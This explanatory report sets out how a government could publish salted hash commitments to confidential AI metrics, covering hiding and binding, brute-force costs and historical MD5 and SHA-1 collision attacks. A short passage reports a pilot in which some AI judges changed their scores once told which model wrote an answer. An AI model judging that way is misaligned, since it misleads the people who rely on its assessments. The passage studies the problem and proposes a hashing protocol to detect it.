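# Publishing hashes of confidential AI metrics: how a state could commit to figures without disclosing them, and what that proves

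## What would a state publish, and what problem would that solve?

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes the contents of a hidden document. The owner can keep the document secret indefinitely, but if they later reveal it, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Cryptographers have used commitments for decades, in applications such as sealed-bid auctions and electronic voting. A government could use the technique for confidential figures about its AI systems, such as how many chips it runs, how its models score on tests and how often something goes wrong. It would publish a commitment at fixed intervals and keep the figures to itself. In this report, "the state" means that government, and "outsiders" means everyone who might want to check it without access to the figures, including other governments, a treaty body, researchers and the public.

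### Why outsiders want figures and states withhold them

The United States is a current example. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The White House says it finalized the voluntary framework for this on August 1, but it did not publish the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents a month later. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release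 Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

The Commerce Department's AI testers have also stopped publishing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report in June that the administration had told them to stop publishing their findings about leading models. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. These scores concern private companies' models rather than the government's own, but in both cases a government holds the numbers and outsiders can't see them.

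The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to this secrecy because a government test is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and a hidden test can't do that. It also argues that hidden tests invite the suspicion that a company passed through political connections. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch, for *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

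Daniel Kokotajlo worries about a later stage, when a developer has built AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the developer's leaders would hide it, leaving a few dozen people to work out whether the system was trustworthy. He wants companies to promise that, once their models reach certain scores, they will post their best internal results on every capability of interest.

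Governments also have reasons to want evidence about one another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that trusted ways of checking claims about advanced AI can lower the risk of an arms race. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) adds that preventing a war might require credible evidence that a rival is not diverting its civilian AI resources to military use.

Several of the same people also make a serious case for secrecy. Harack notes that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is most severe where something as basic as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. Even the Cato Institute accepts that a government should withhold details that would help someone mount a cyberattack. Kokotajlo used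 to oppose openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will learn what is going on regardless. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He grants that disclosure would let various bad actors find things out sooner.

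Whether a state should publish its figures depends largely on how much a rival would learn from them that its spies hadn't already found. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest when the rival is a great power with a good intelligence service, and weaker for smaller governments and criminal groups, which might well learn something new from a published hacking score. So a state could accept most of the case for accountability and still decline to publish a quarter's figures during that quarter.

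*We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in Transformer, called on AI companies to disclose more. One reader replied that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra and asked for practical mechanisms. Commitments are one such mechanism, and they solve a narrow problem. Suppose that in 2029 a government announces that AI did 38% of its AI research tasks in the third quarter of 2027. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials wrote that number down in 2027 or chose it in 2029 because it suited them. A commitment published in 2027 would show that they wrote it down then, but not whether it was true.

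### From hash function to opening

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, one of the standard hash functions, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is a five-line note or a thousand-page report. The digest is usually written as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

The same input always gives the same digest, on any computer, but a slightly different input gives a digest that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes that to ef537f25. Unlike encrypted text, a digest has no key that turns it back into the input. The only known way to find the input behind a SHA-256 digest is to guess inputs, hash each one and see whether the result matches.

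Guessing is a real danger for a short list of figures, so the state does not hash the list alone. It first adds a salt, a long secret random number. Let *r* be the metrics record, meaning the confidential document of figures for one period, *s* the salt and H the hash function. The state computes

D = H(*s* ‖ *r*),

where the sign ‖ means that the salt and the record stand one after the other as a single piece of data. When the state publishes D, that published value is the commitment. In Harack's description, a commitment lets people identify data securely without seeing any of it.

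The procedure has two steps, which may lie years apart:

1. **Commit.** Officials write the record in a format they have announced beforehand, draw a fresh salt, compute the digest and publish it with the date. They store the record and the salt somewhere safe.
2. **Open.** Officials publish the record and the salt. Anyone can then put the two together, run the hash function and compare the result with the digest from the earlier date.

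To open the commitment, the state reveals the record and its salt. If their digest matches the published one, the record is the one the state fixed. If it doesn't, something has changed, though the reason may be innocent. A clerk who typed "412,000" in 2027 and "412000" in 2029 would produce two different digests, which is why the format matters. A state that loses the salt can no longer open its commitment.

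### Country A

Imagine a Country A that does this every quarter, starting in January 2027. Its record holds five figures. For the third quarter, with invented values, it reads:

| Figure | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI chips in state-controlled data centres | 412,000 |
| Computing operations in the largest training run | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Score on an agreed hacking evaluation | 67% |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI did | 38% |
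| Serious incidents | 4 |

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of Country A's figure. The hacking evaluation is a fixed set of tasks in which a model tries to break into computer systems, and Country A records the result as a whole-number percentage.

People already discuss disclosing figures close to the first three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the number of AI chips in use among the things a verification system could track. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) names expected computing operations and expected capability level among the facts a company could share before a training run, either publicly or only with trusted parties. The last two figures depend more on judgment, because somebody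 has to decide what counts as a research task or a serious incident before counting them.

After one quarter, an outsider has only a 64-character string and the date it appeared. The string reveals none of the five figures. The outsider can't tell whether Country A typed the characters at random, although if it did, it could never produce a matching opening.

After eight quarters, the outsider has eight digests totaling 512 characters. The outsider can tell from them whether Country A published every quarter but cannot see any trend in the figures, because the digest for a quarter with four incidents does not resemble the digest for a quarter with five. Even two quarters with identical figures would have unrelated digests, since each record gets its own salt.

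Early in 2029 Country A opens the record for the third quarter of 2027 by revealing the five entries in the table and the salt. The outsider recomputes the digest and finds that it matches the third string. The match shows that these exact entries existed when Country A published that string. If officials had since changed the number of incidents from four to two, the altered record would have failed the check. The other seven records stay sealed. In this simplest version Country A has to reveal all five figures for a quarter or none of them, and nothing in the mathematics requires it to open any quarter.

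The scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that a commitment does not reveal the record behind it. Without this property, Country A would be giving its figures away and would have no reason to take part. Binding means that Country A cannot open one commitment to two different records. If it could, outsiders would have no reason to care about the strings.

### A proposal, and what exists today

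No government is known to publish commitments to figures about its AI systems. Country A's scheme is a proposal that combines parts people already understand. Hash functions and commitments are ordinary tools of computer security, and arms-control researchers have designed hashed declarations for nuclear weapons.

The most similar schemes within AI are also proposals. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests placing an exact copy of a deployed AI system in escrow and revealing it on a schedule fixed in advance, so that people can then check its hash. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer publish, before training begins, one digest that fixes the model's design, training data and starting values. Both schemes commit to the system itself, whereas Country A commits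 only to statements about its systems. This is far easier but proves much less, since an official can type any number into a record.

AI rules that use a number have the same weakness. Most use training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model, and they take the reported figure on trust. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order also set a threshold, of 10²⁶ operations, until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both rely on developers to report their own compute, because there is no technical way to check the claim. Under those rules a company at least reports to a separate regulator, whereas Country A would be reporting on itself.

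The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It expects that checks run by the chips themselves would take a few years to develop and install widely. Until then, it suggests, verification would have to begin with other techniques, and it names self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

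## Why can outsiders not work out the figures from the hash?

The salt keeps Country A's figures secret. The hash function's one-way property alone would protect only inputs that nobody could guess, and anyone can guess a whole-number percentage.

### One-way, but only for inputs nobody can guess

Hash functions are designed to be one-way, a property called preimage resistance. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as the computational infeasibility of finding an input that produces a given, randomly chosen digest. Such an input is called a preimage. For SHA-256, finding one should take about 2²⁵⁶ hashes, a number with 78 digits. Dang knew of no shortcut in 2012, and neither did Philippe, Glaser and Felten in 2019, when they presented their design for hashed nuclear declarations in *A Cryptographic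 Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*.

The definition depends on the words "randomly chosen". Philippe and colleagues explain that the inputs must come from a random distribution with high entropy, which means that there are far too many likely inputs for anyone to try them all. A test score doesn't meet this condition. Suppose Country A published only the SHA-256 digest of its hacking score, which is a whole number from 0 to 100. An outsider with a phone could hash all 101 candidates in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the published digest.

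Putting all five figures into one record makes the list of candidates longer, but not long enough. Here is a reasonable guess at the range of each entry:

| Figure | Possible entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Multiples of 1,000, up to a million | 1,000 |
| Computing operations | Two significant digits, across five powers of ten | 450 |
| Hacking score | 0% to 100% | 101 |
| Share of research tasks | 0% to 100% | 101 |
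| Serious incidents | 0 to 99 | 100 |

The number of possible records is

1,000 × 450 × 101 × 101 × 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹¹.

At ten billion hashes a second, an attacker could try all of them in 46 seconds, and current hardware is faster. *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, published by the password-security company Specops in March 2026, gives SHA-256 rates for several chips. An RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming, computes 27.7 billion hashes a second and would finish the list in about 17 seconds. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that costs more than $30,000, would need 30 seconds, because its designers gave up much of the integer arithmetic that hashing uses. In a July test reported in Specops' *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?*, a machine with eight RTX 5090s reached 221 billion hashes a second, which would finish the list in about two seconds. Comparable hardware rents for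 around $5 an hour, so the search would cost less than a cent.

These rates are for short passwords. A record with headings and dates might take several times longer to hash, but an outsider could still test every candidate. More precise figures would add little protection either. If Country A recorded its exact number of chips instead of rounding to the nearest thousand, the list would be 1,000 times as long, and the eight-card machine would need 35 minutes to get through it.

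A rival who already has a suspicion can also use an unsalted digest to test it. Halevi and Micali note in their 1996 cryptography paper, *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, that anyone who receives a plain hash can use it to rule out candidate messages. If an informant sold a rival what was supposedly Country A's record, the rival could hash it and immediately learn whether it was genuine.

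### What a salt has to be

If Country A uses a salt, it publishes H(*s* ‖ *r*), and an attacker has to guess the salt *s* and the record *r* together. A 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Trying every salt with one candidate record would take the eight-card machine about 10⁵⁸ years.

This only works if the salt is random. Even a long salt can have few possible values if a poor generator produced it. If Country A's software expanded each 256-bit salt from a 32-bit starting value, for example, there would be only 4.3 billion possible salts. The eight-card machine could try every salt with every record in about 280 years. At $5 an hour, that would cost $12 million, which a rival government could easily afford, and renting 5,000 machines would cut the time to three weeks.

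Country A also has to guard the salt as closely as the record until the opening. An attacker who obtains the salt can put it in front of every guess, and the search again takes two seconds.

Finally, each period needs a new salt. If Country A reused one, two quarters with identical figures would have identical digests, and outsiders would see that the figures matched. Opening a record would reveal more, because the opening includes the salt. Once Country A opened the record for the third quarter of 2027, anyone could use that salt to recover the other seven records in a single two-second search. For the same reason, a scheme that lets the state open entries one at a time needs a separate salt for each entry.

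### The hiding game

Cryptographers define hiding through a game between the state and an attacker:

1. The attacker chooses any two records, *r*₀ and *r*₁.
2. The state picks one of them by flipping a fair coin, draws a fresh salt and hands over the commitment.
3. The attacker guesses which record is in it.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. A scheme is hiding if no attacker with feasible computing power can win with a probability noticeably above ½. The attacker knows everything about the record except the result of one coin flip, so a hiding scheme will protect Country A even if spies have narrowed its figures down to two possibilities. A hash without a salt is not hiding, because the attacker can hash both records and see which one matches.

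H(*s* ‖ *r*) passes this test if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealized function. The lecture slides *Computer Security* (Jacobs and Daemen, 2016) compare a random oracle to a company that answers letters. An employee makes up a random reply to each new letter and files a copy, so that the company can send the same reply if the letter comes again. With such a function, a commitment reveals nothing about the record to anyone who hasn't queried the oracle with the exact salt. After *q* attempts, the chance of having guessed the right 256-bit salt is at most *q*/2²⁵⁶.

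Real hash functions only approximate this ideal. Cryptographers usually require them to be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Halevi and Micali point out that collision resistance doesn't guarantee hiding, even when the sender adds a long random string. A collision-resistant function might still leak part of its input. For example, a function could compute the SHA-256 digest and append the last ten bits of the input. It would be at least as collision-resistant as SHA-256, because any collision in it is also a collision in SHA-256, but it would reveal the last ten bits of every record. There is no particular reason to think that SHA-256 has a flaw like this, but anyone who relies on H(*s* ‖ *r*) is assuming that it doesn't.

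### Secrets that have to last for decades

Once Country A has published a digest, anyone can keep a copy and attack it decades later with better computers and mathematics. Cryptographers therefore consider a hypothetical attacker with unlimited computing power, who can try every salt with every record. A scheme that withstands this attacker will also withstand any future discovery about the hash function.

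A long enough salt can leave even this attacker in doubt, because wrong records can also fit the published digest. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, so if the hash function spreads its outputs as a random function would, the average number of salts that make a given wrong record fit is the number of possible salts divided by 2²⁵⁶.

| Salt length | Salts that fit a given wrong record, on average | What the unlimited attacker learns |
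|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2⁻¹²⁸, so in practice none | The true record |
| 256 bits | 1 | That about 37% of the wrong records are wrong |
| 512 bits | 2²⁵⁶ | Almost nothing |

With a 512-bit salt, every candidate record matches the hash under a huge number of possible salts, so an attacker has almost no basis for preferring one record to another. A 512-bit salt needs only 32 more bytes of storage than a 256-bit one, so there is little reason to use a shorter one.

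The table assumes that the hash function is well behaved, though. Halevi and Micali describe how an attacker with unlimited computing power could exploit one that isn't. For each of two candidate messages, the attacker would count the inputs that produce the published digest, then guess the message with more. Halevi and Micali's construction removes the need for the assumption. With SHA-256 as the hash function H, the construction works as follows.

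1. Hash the record to get a 256-bit value *m* = H(*r*).
2. Draw a random string *x* of 1,540 bits. (The general formula is 4*k* + 2*n* + 4, where *k* is the length of a digest and *n* the length of *m*, both 256 here.)
3. Compute *y* = H(*x*).
4. Choose a grid of bits *A*, with 256 rows and 1,540 columns, by drawing one random bit for each diagonal and repeating it all the way along. Then set *b* = *m* − *Ax*, using arithmetic in which every digit is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.
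5. Publish *A*, *b* and *y*. To open the commitment later, reveal *r* and *x*.

Anyone can then check that H(*x*) = *y* and that *Ax* + *b* = H(*r*). Each diagonal of *A* repeats a single bit, so 1,795 bits describe the whole grid. Adding *b* and *y* brings the commitment to about 2,300 bits. That is nine times the length of an ordinary digest, but still trivial for a document that appears four times a year.

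The record is hidden because *x* is much longer than *y*. On average, about 2¹²⁸⁴ different strings *x* hash to the same *y*, so someone who sees *y* still knows very little about *x*. Multiplying by *A* mixes that uncertainty into a 256-bit value *Ax* that looks almost random, and this value masks *m* in *b*, much as a one-time pad conceals a message. Halevi and Micali prove that the commitments to any two messages have nearly the same probability distribution. The gap between the distributions is less than 2⁻²⁵⁶ in this example, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power wins the hiding game with probability barely above ½.

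That proof relies only on the length of the hash function's digest, so the records from 2027 would stay hidden even if someone completely broke SHA-256 in 2045. Collision resistance matters only for stopping the state from opening the commitment to a different record.

No scheme of this type can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If many records fit a commitment, a state with unlimited power could find a second one and open that instead. Halevi and Micali's construction makes hiding unconditional, which is the better choice for long-lived secrets. Hiding has to last as long as the figures are sensitive, while binding only has to last until the state opens the record. Country A's chip count from 2027 will probably interest only historians by 2060, so a plain hash with a 512-bit salt is good enough for it. The Halevi-Micali proof is worth the small extra trouble if a record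 describes a weakness that could still exist decades later.

### When the salt can't be secret

Sometimes people need to check their own guesses against a digest, so everything except the answer has to be public. The usual way to hinder a search through likely answers is slow hashing, which makes each guess slower to test. Websites use it for passwords. They normally store each user's salt next to the hashed password, where a thief can read both. A public salt still prevents the thief from using one precomputed table of hashed passwords against every user, but it doesn't protect a weak password from a direct search. Functions such as Argon2id therefore use a lot of memory and many rounds of computation for every guess.

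*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies this idea to tests of dangerous knowledge in AI models. An ordinary benchmark comes with an answer key, and the answer key to a bioterrorism exam would help terrorists. In Bricman's protocol, experts write questions and hash their answers with a slow function, using the question as the salt. An auditor then sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their digests agree, which lets the auditor check the quality of the answers without seeing them. Once the auditor publishes the questions and digests, a developer can hash a model's answers and count the matches.

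The answers have to be obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. An attacker could find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both options. For anything harder, Bricman expects dictionary attacks, in which someone hashes a list of plausible answers. To slow these attacks, Bricman proposes Argon2id settings that allow about one guess a minute on one processor core. Hashing a list of 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand.

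Bricman also foresaw that attackers could use a language model to rank the most likely answers first. A model that rarely gets an answer right the first time may well get it within a hundred tries. Bricman replies that the protocol only has to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the knowledge, and that a model that needs few guesses already contains some of that knowledge. The second reply seems right for measuring the model, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted the answer to stay secret. The attack also gets easier as models improve, while the published digests stay the same.

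Slow hashing would be a poor substitute for a secret salt in Country A's case. In the July test by Specops, the eight-card machine computed only 490 Argon2id hashes a second, about 451 million times fewer than with SHA-256. At that rate, searching all of Country A's possible records would take 30 years instead of two seconds. But a single server processor that sells for as little as $2,100 was faster, at 730 a second, and a thousand of them would finish in about a week. An attacker who already knew the chip count and the size of the largest training run would have only about a million records left to try, which would take the eight-card machine 35 minutes. If Country A had published a hash of its hacking score alone, the 101 guesses would take 0.2 seconds. Bricman's settings are much slower, but even with those, the 101 guesses would take less than two hours on one core.

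Later benchmarks have protected their answers in other ways. *QuArch* (2025), which tests reasoning about computer architecture, encrypts its answers on disk, restricts access and holds back a private set of questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which covers one of the fields Bricman was worried about, restricts access to its full set of 107 evaluations and describes this as accepted practice in biosecurity research. Secrecy also has drawbacks. According to *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, everyone has to trust the organization that holds the test, and developers can still tune their models to it by submitting repeatedly. *CapBencher* offers a compromise, which is to write questions with several equally correct answers and publish one of them at random. This can expose cheating, but it wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge from being published. If every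 question has two correct answers, a model without access to the published ones should score about 50% at best, so a much higher score suggests that it had access.

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) use AI models to judge other models' answers. In their small pilot, some judges gave different scores once they were told which model had written an answer. In their protocol, the judge's software hashes the score with a secret salt and records the digest on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, before it receives the identity of the model that wrote the answer. It later reveals the score and the salt so that they can be checked. The salt can stay secret until then because nobody else needs to test guesses against the digest, and the same is true of Country A's figures.

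## Why can the state not change the figures afterwards?

Country A writes the record, draws the salt and decides what to publish, so outsiders need protection from it. Suppose officials want to change the number of serious incidents recorded for the third quarter of 2027 from four to two. They can alter the record and try it with as many salts as they like, and the check will pass if any of those salts produces the published digest. The amount of computation needed to find one depends mostly on when they start looking.

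### Cheating is cheaper with a plan

If officials committed honestly in 2027 and want to change the figures in 2029, they have to find different figures that produce the digest already published. With a digest of *n* bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(-n), so they should expect to need about 2^n attempts. A hash function is second-preimage resistant if nobody, given one input, can feasibly find a different input with the same digest, whether by guessing or by a faster method.

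Officials who intend to cheat from the start have an easier job. Before publishing anything, they write one record with four incidents and another with two. They hash each record with 2^(n/2) different salts, which gives two lists of digests, and look for a digest that appears in both. Taking one digest from each list gives 2^(n/2) × 2^(n/2) = 2^n possible pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^(-n), so they should expect about one match. They publish that digest, and in 2029 they reveal whichever record suits them.

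Collision resistance prevents the state from finding two different records with the same hash, even though it chooses both. Someone tampering with a file that an honest company has already hashed needs a second preimage, meaning a different file that matches the company's digest. Country A chooses its own digest and could search for a matching pair of records before publishing it, so binding depends on collision resistance. The salt doesn't protect outsiders here, because officials can vary it to create endless versions of each record for that search.

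Philippe and colleagues give the same costs for a brute-force attack, about 2^(n/2) hashes for a collision and 2^n for a second preimage. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶. Both are out of reach, but only if Country A publishes the whole digest. A press office might prefer to print the first 16 characters. This table shows roughly what that would do, using the eight-card machine from the last section, which computes 221 billion hashes a second:

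| Characters published | Bits | Time to find a collision | Time to find a second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | Under a microsecond | 0.02 seconds |
| 16 | 64 | 0.02 seconds | 2.6 years |
| 32 | 128 | 2.6 years | 5 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 64 | 256 | 5 × 10¹⁹ years | 2 × 10⁵⁸ years |

Halving the length of a digest reduces the work needed to attack it to its square root. The 32-character version is the most misleading, because it would stop officials who decided to replace the figures after publishing the digest, but not officials who had prepared two sets of figures with the same digest beforehand. A thousand rented machines would find such a pair, called a collision, in about a day, for around $120,000.

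### The election that MD5 predicted

The table assumes that brute force is the best attack. For two widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, that stopped being true.

In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published an MD5 digest shared by twelve PDFs they had made, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They presented the digest as proof that they had predicted the winner with a PlayStation 3, and said they would reveal the matching PDF after the vote. They explained the trick at the same time.

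MD5 has a flaw that allows a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker writes two different texts, then computes meaningless filler for each so that both files have the same digest. Giving twelve files the same digest takes eleven such steps. The three researchers who did this with PDFs put the filler in a part of the file that viewers don't display, so each one looked like an ordinary one-line prediction. Country A could do the same for its incident count. Preparing a hundred versions of the record, from 0 incidents to 99, would take 99 steps.

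The idea behind the stunt came from John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno, whose 2006 paper *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* covers a harder case, in which the cheat doesn't know in advance what the document will have to say. Their attack works on hash functions that process their input in blocks and carry an internal value from each block to the next, as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all do:

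1. Start with 2^k different internal values. Find blocks that make them merge in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, like the draw of a knockout tournament, until one value is left.
2. Publish the digest that follows from that last value.
3. Once the outcome is known, write the document. Then search for a block that leads from it to any of the 2^k starting values, and add the blocks that lead from there to the end.

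The search in step 3 takes about 2^(n-k) hashes instead of 2^n, because matching any of the starting values is enough. More starting values shorten the search but lengthen the tournament. The total is smallest when *k* is about a third of *n*, at around 2^(2n/3) hashes. For SHA-256 that is about 2¹⁷², so nobody will herd it by this method. The attack takes more work than finding a collision and less than finding a second preimage, which makes sense because the cheat prepares for it before choosing the false figures.

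A government can also fake a prediction much more easily by publishing several rival commitments and opening only the convenient one, which no hash function can prevent.

### What SHA-1 cost to break

SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ hashes. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a faster theoretical attack. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual collision, two PDFs with different background colors and the same digest. They needed about 2⁶³ hashes, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. They estimated that the larger part of the work would cost $110,000 at the cheapest cloud prices.

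The two PDFs had to be identical up to the filler. Both files stored the same two backgrounds, and the filler determined which one appeared. Needing identical beginnings makes it awkward to cheat with two different records. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that restriction with a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They ran 900 gaming graphics cards for two months and paid about $75,000. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and that the cost of an ordinary SHA-1 collision had fallen to $11,000.

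These attacks don't let a state change a record it honestly committed to in the past. If it committed to one record with SHA-1 in 1999, a collision attack from 2017 doesn't help, because the state would have had to prepare the second record before publishing the hash. Replacing the record afterwards would take a second-preimage attack, and nobody has published a practical one on MD5 or SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues therefore see a danger to past declarations only if a new collision attack also yields second preimages. They add that people had expected a SHA-1 collision for many years before it came.

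A state may know of an attack on a hash function before the public does. In 2012 researchers found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere. Its makers, almost certainly a government, had forged a Microsoft certificate with a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, using a method nobody had published. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. So the absence of a public attack on the day of a commitment is good evidence that most governments don't have one. It is weaker evidence for the few with large codebreaking agencies, which are also among the governments whose AI figures outsiders most want to see.

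SHA-256 has a good security margin. After two decades of attempts by many people, researchers produced a practical collision in 2024, but only for a version cut down to 31 of its 64 steps.

### Perfect for one side only

A scheme could bind even a state with unlimited computing power, but the state would have to give up perfect hiding. Perfect hiding requires every possible record to fit the published value under some salt, so a state with unlimited computing power could find a salt that fits a different record, such as one showing two incidents.

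With H(*s* ‖ *r*), the length of the salt compared with the length of the digest decides which side gets the better protection. The table assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one and that the format allows only the 4.6 × 10¹¹ records counted in the last section:

| Digest | Salt | A rival with unlimited power | A state with unlimited power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 512 bits | Learns almost nothing | Can open any record it likes |
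| 512 bits | 128 bits | Finds the true record | Almost certainly has only one record to open |

The second row follows from counting the possible inputs and digests. With 128-bit salts, there are about 2¹⁶⁷ possible inputs, which form about 2³³³ pairs. There are 2⁵¹² possible digests, so the chance that at least one pair shares a digest is about 2⁻¹⁷⁹.

A state will prefer the first row, because it can't take back a leaked secret. A rival that suspects the state of having secret mathematics has reason to ask for the second. Nobody has unlimited computing power, and no known computer comes close to breaking either version, so the two sides are negotiating over who would be harmed if someone broke the hash function. Country A could accept the second row at little risk for figures it means to open within two years anyway, but it would be unwise to do so for figures that reveal a weakness that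 might last for decades.

### Two functions, and a fresh commitment

The parties can also avoid relying on a single hash function. The simplest combination publishes two digests of the same input side by side:

D = H₁(*s* ‖ *r*) ‖ H₂(*s* ‖ *r*).

To change the figures undetected, the state would need two different inputs that have the same hash under H₁ and also the same hash under H₂, so the pair is binding if either function is collision-resistant. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each party propose a function it trusts, and one proposal for verifying nuclear warheads pairs an American function with a Russian one. For AI figures, China might not want to rely on SHA-256, which the NSA designed, and could add its own standard, SM3.

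Even agencies of the same government can differ over which hash functions to trust. NIST chose SHA-3 through a public competition, but *CNSA and SHA3-256 usage within IETF's HPKE* (Andersen, 2025) quotes NSA guidance that the agency has not approved SHA-3 as a general-purpose hash and allows it only in prescribed cases. An American agency bound by that guidance could not switch to SHA-3 merely because a treaty partner preferred it.

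When digests from two hash functions are published side by side, the figures stay fully hidden only if neither function leaks part of its input. That would matter if a rival proposed a function with a hidden flaw. The cryptographers Marc Fischlin, Anja Lehmann and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed more elaborate combinations that keep several security properties at once, each of which holds as long as at least one of the functions has it. Philippe and colleagues have these combinations in mind for their nuclear declarations.

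Using a second hash function protects the commitment if the first is broken, but otherwise adds little strength. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that, for functions that process input in blocks, finding a collision in both at once takes little more work than finding one in the stronger function. For two 256-bit functions, it takes around 2¹³⁵ hashes rather than the 2²⁵⁶ that the combined 512-bit digest would suggest.

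If doubts arise later, the state can commit again. Philippe and colleagues propose regenerating old commitments with a new combination of functions. In Country A's case, officials would take the old salt *s* and record *r*, draw a fresh salt *t* and publish

D′ = H′(*t* ‖ *s* ‖ *r*),

where H′ is the new function. When they eventually open the record, it has to match both the old digest and D′. From then on, even a complete break of the old function doesn't let them change the figures.

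Officials have to commit again before second preimages become feasible under the old function, or they could commit to a different record in D′. Collisions are a smaller problem. If officials had secretly prepared two records with the same hash in 2027 and committed again in 2031, they would have to choose one of them in 2031. They would not have been bound to a single record for those four years, but they would be from then on.

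Outsiders can't renew the commitment themselves, because they have only the old digest, and hashing it again wouldn't commit the state to the record behind it. A treaty would therefore need to oblige the state to renew on request. Outsiders would learn whether the state had put the same record into both commitments only when it opened them.

### The December 2026 findings

Since December 2, 2026, it has been an open question whether such a renewal is already due. That day, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by a future quantum computer. US agencies also said that day that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat".

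Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that, as of December 6, neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses reduce the standards' security or break them completely.

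On November 30, Anthropic had also published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. The statement describes these papers as unrelated. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) calls them academically very interesting but of little practical use to anyone without a quantum computer larger than the universe.

The best public clue to the undisclosed finding is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes most elliptic curves but omits RSA and the larger curves P-384 and P-521. He infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard the same about one of them, P-256, from a source he considers reliable.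 But Soghoian also cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

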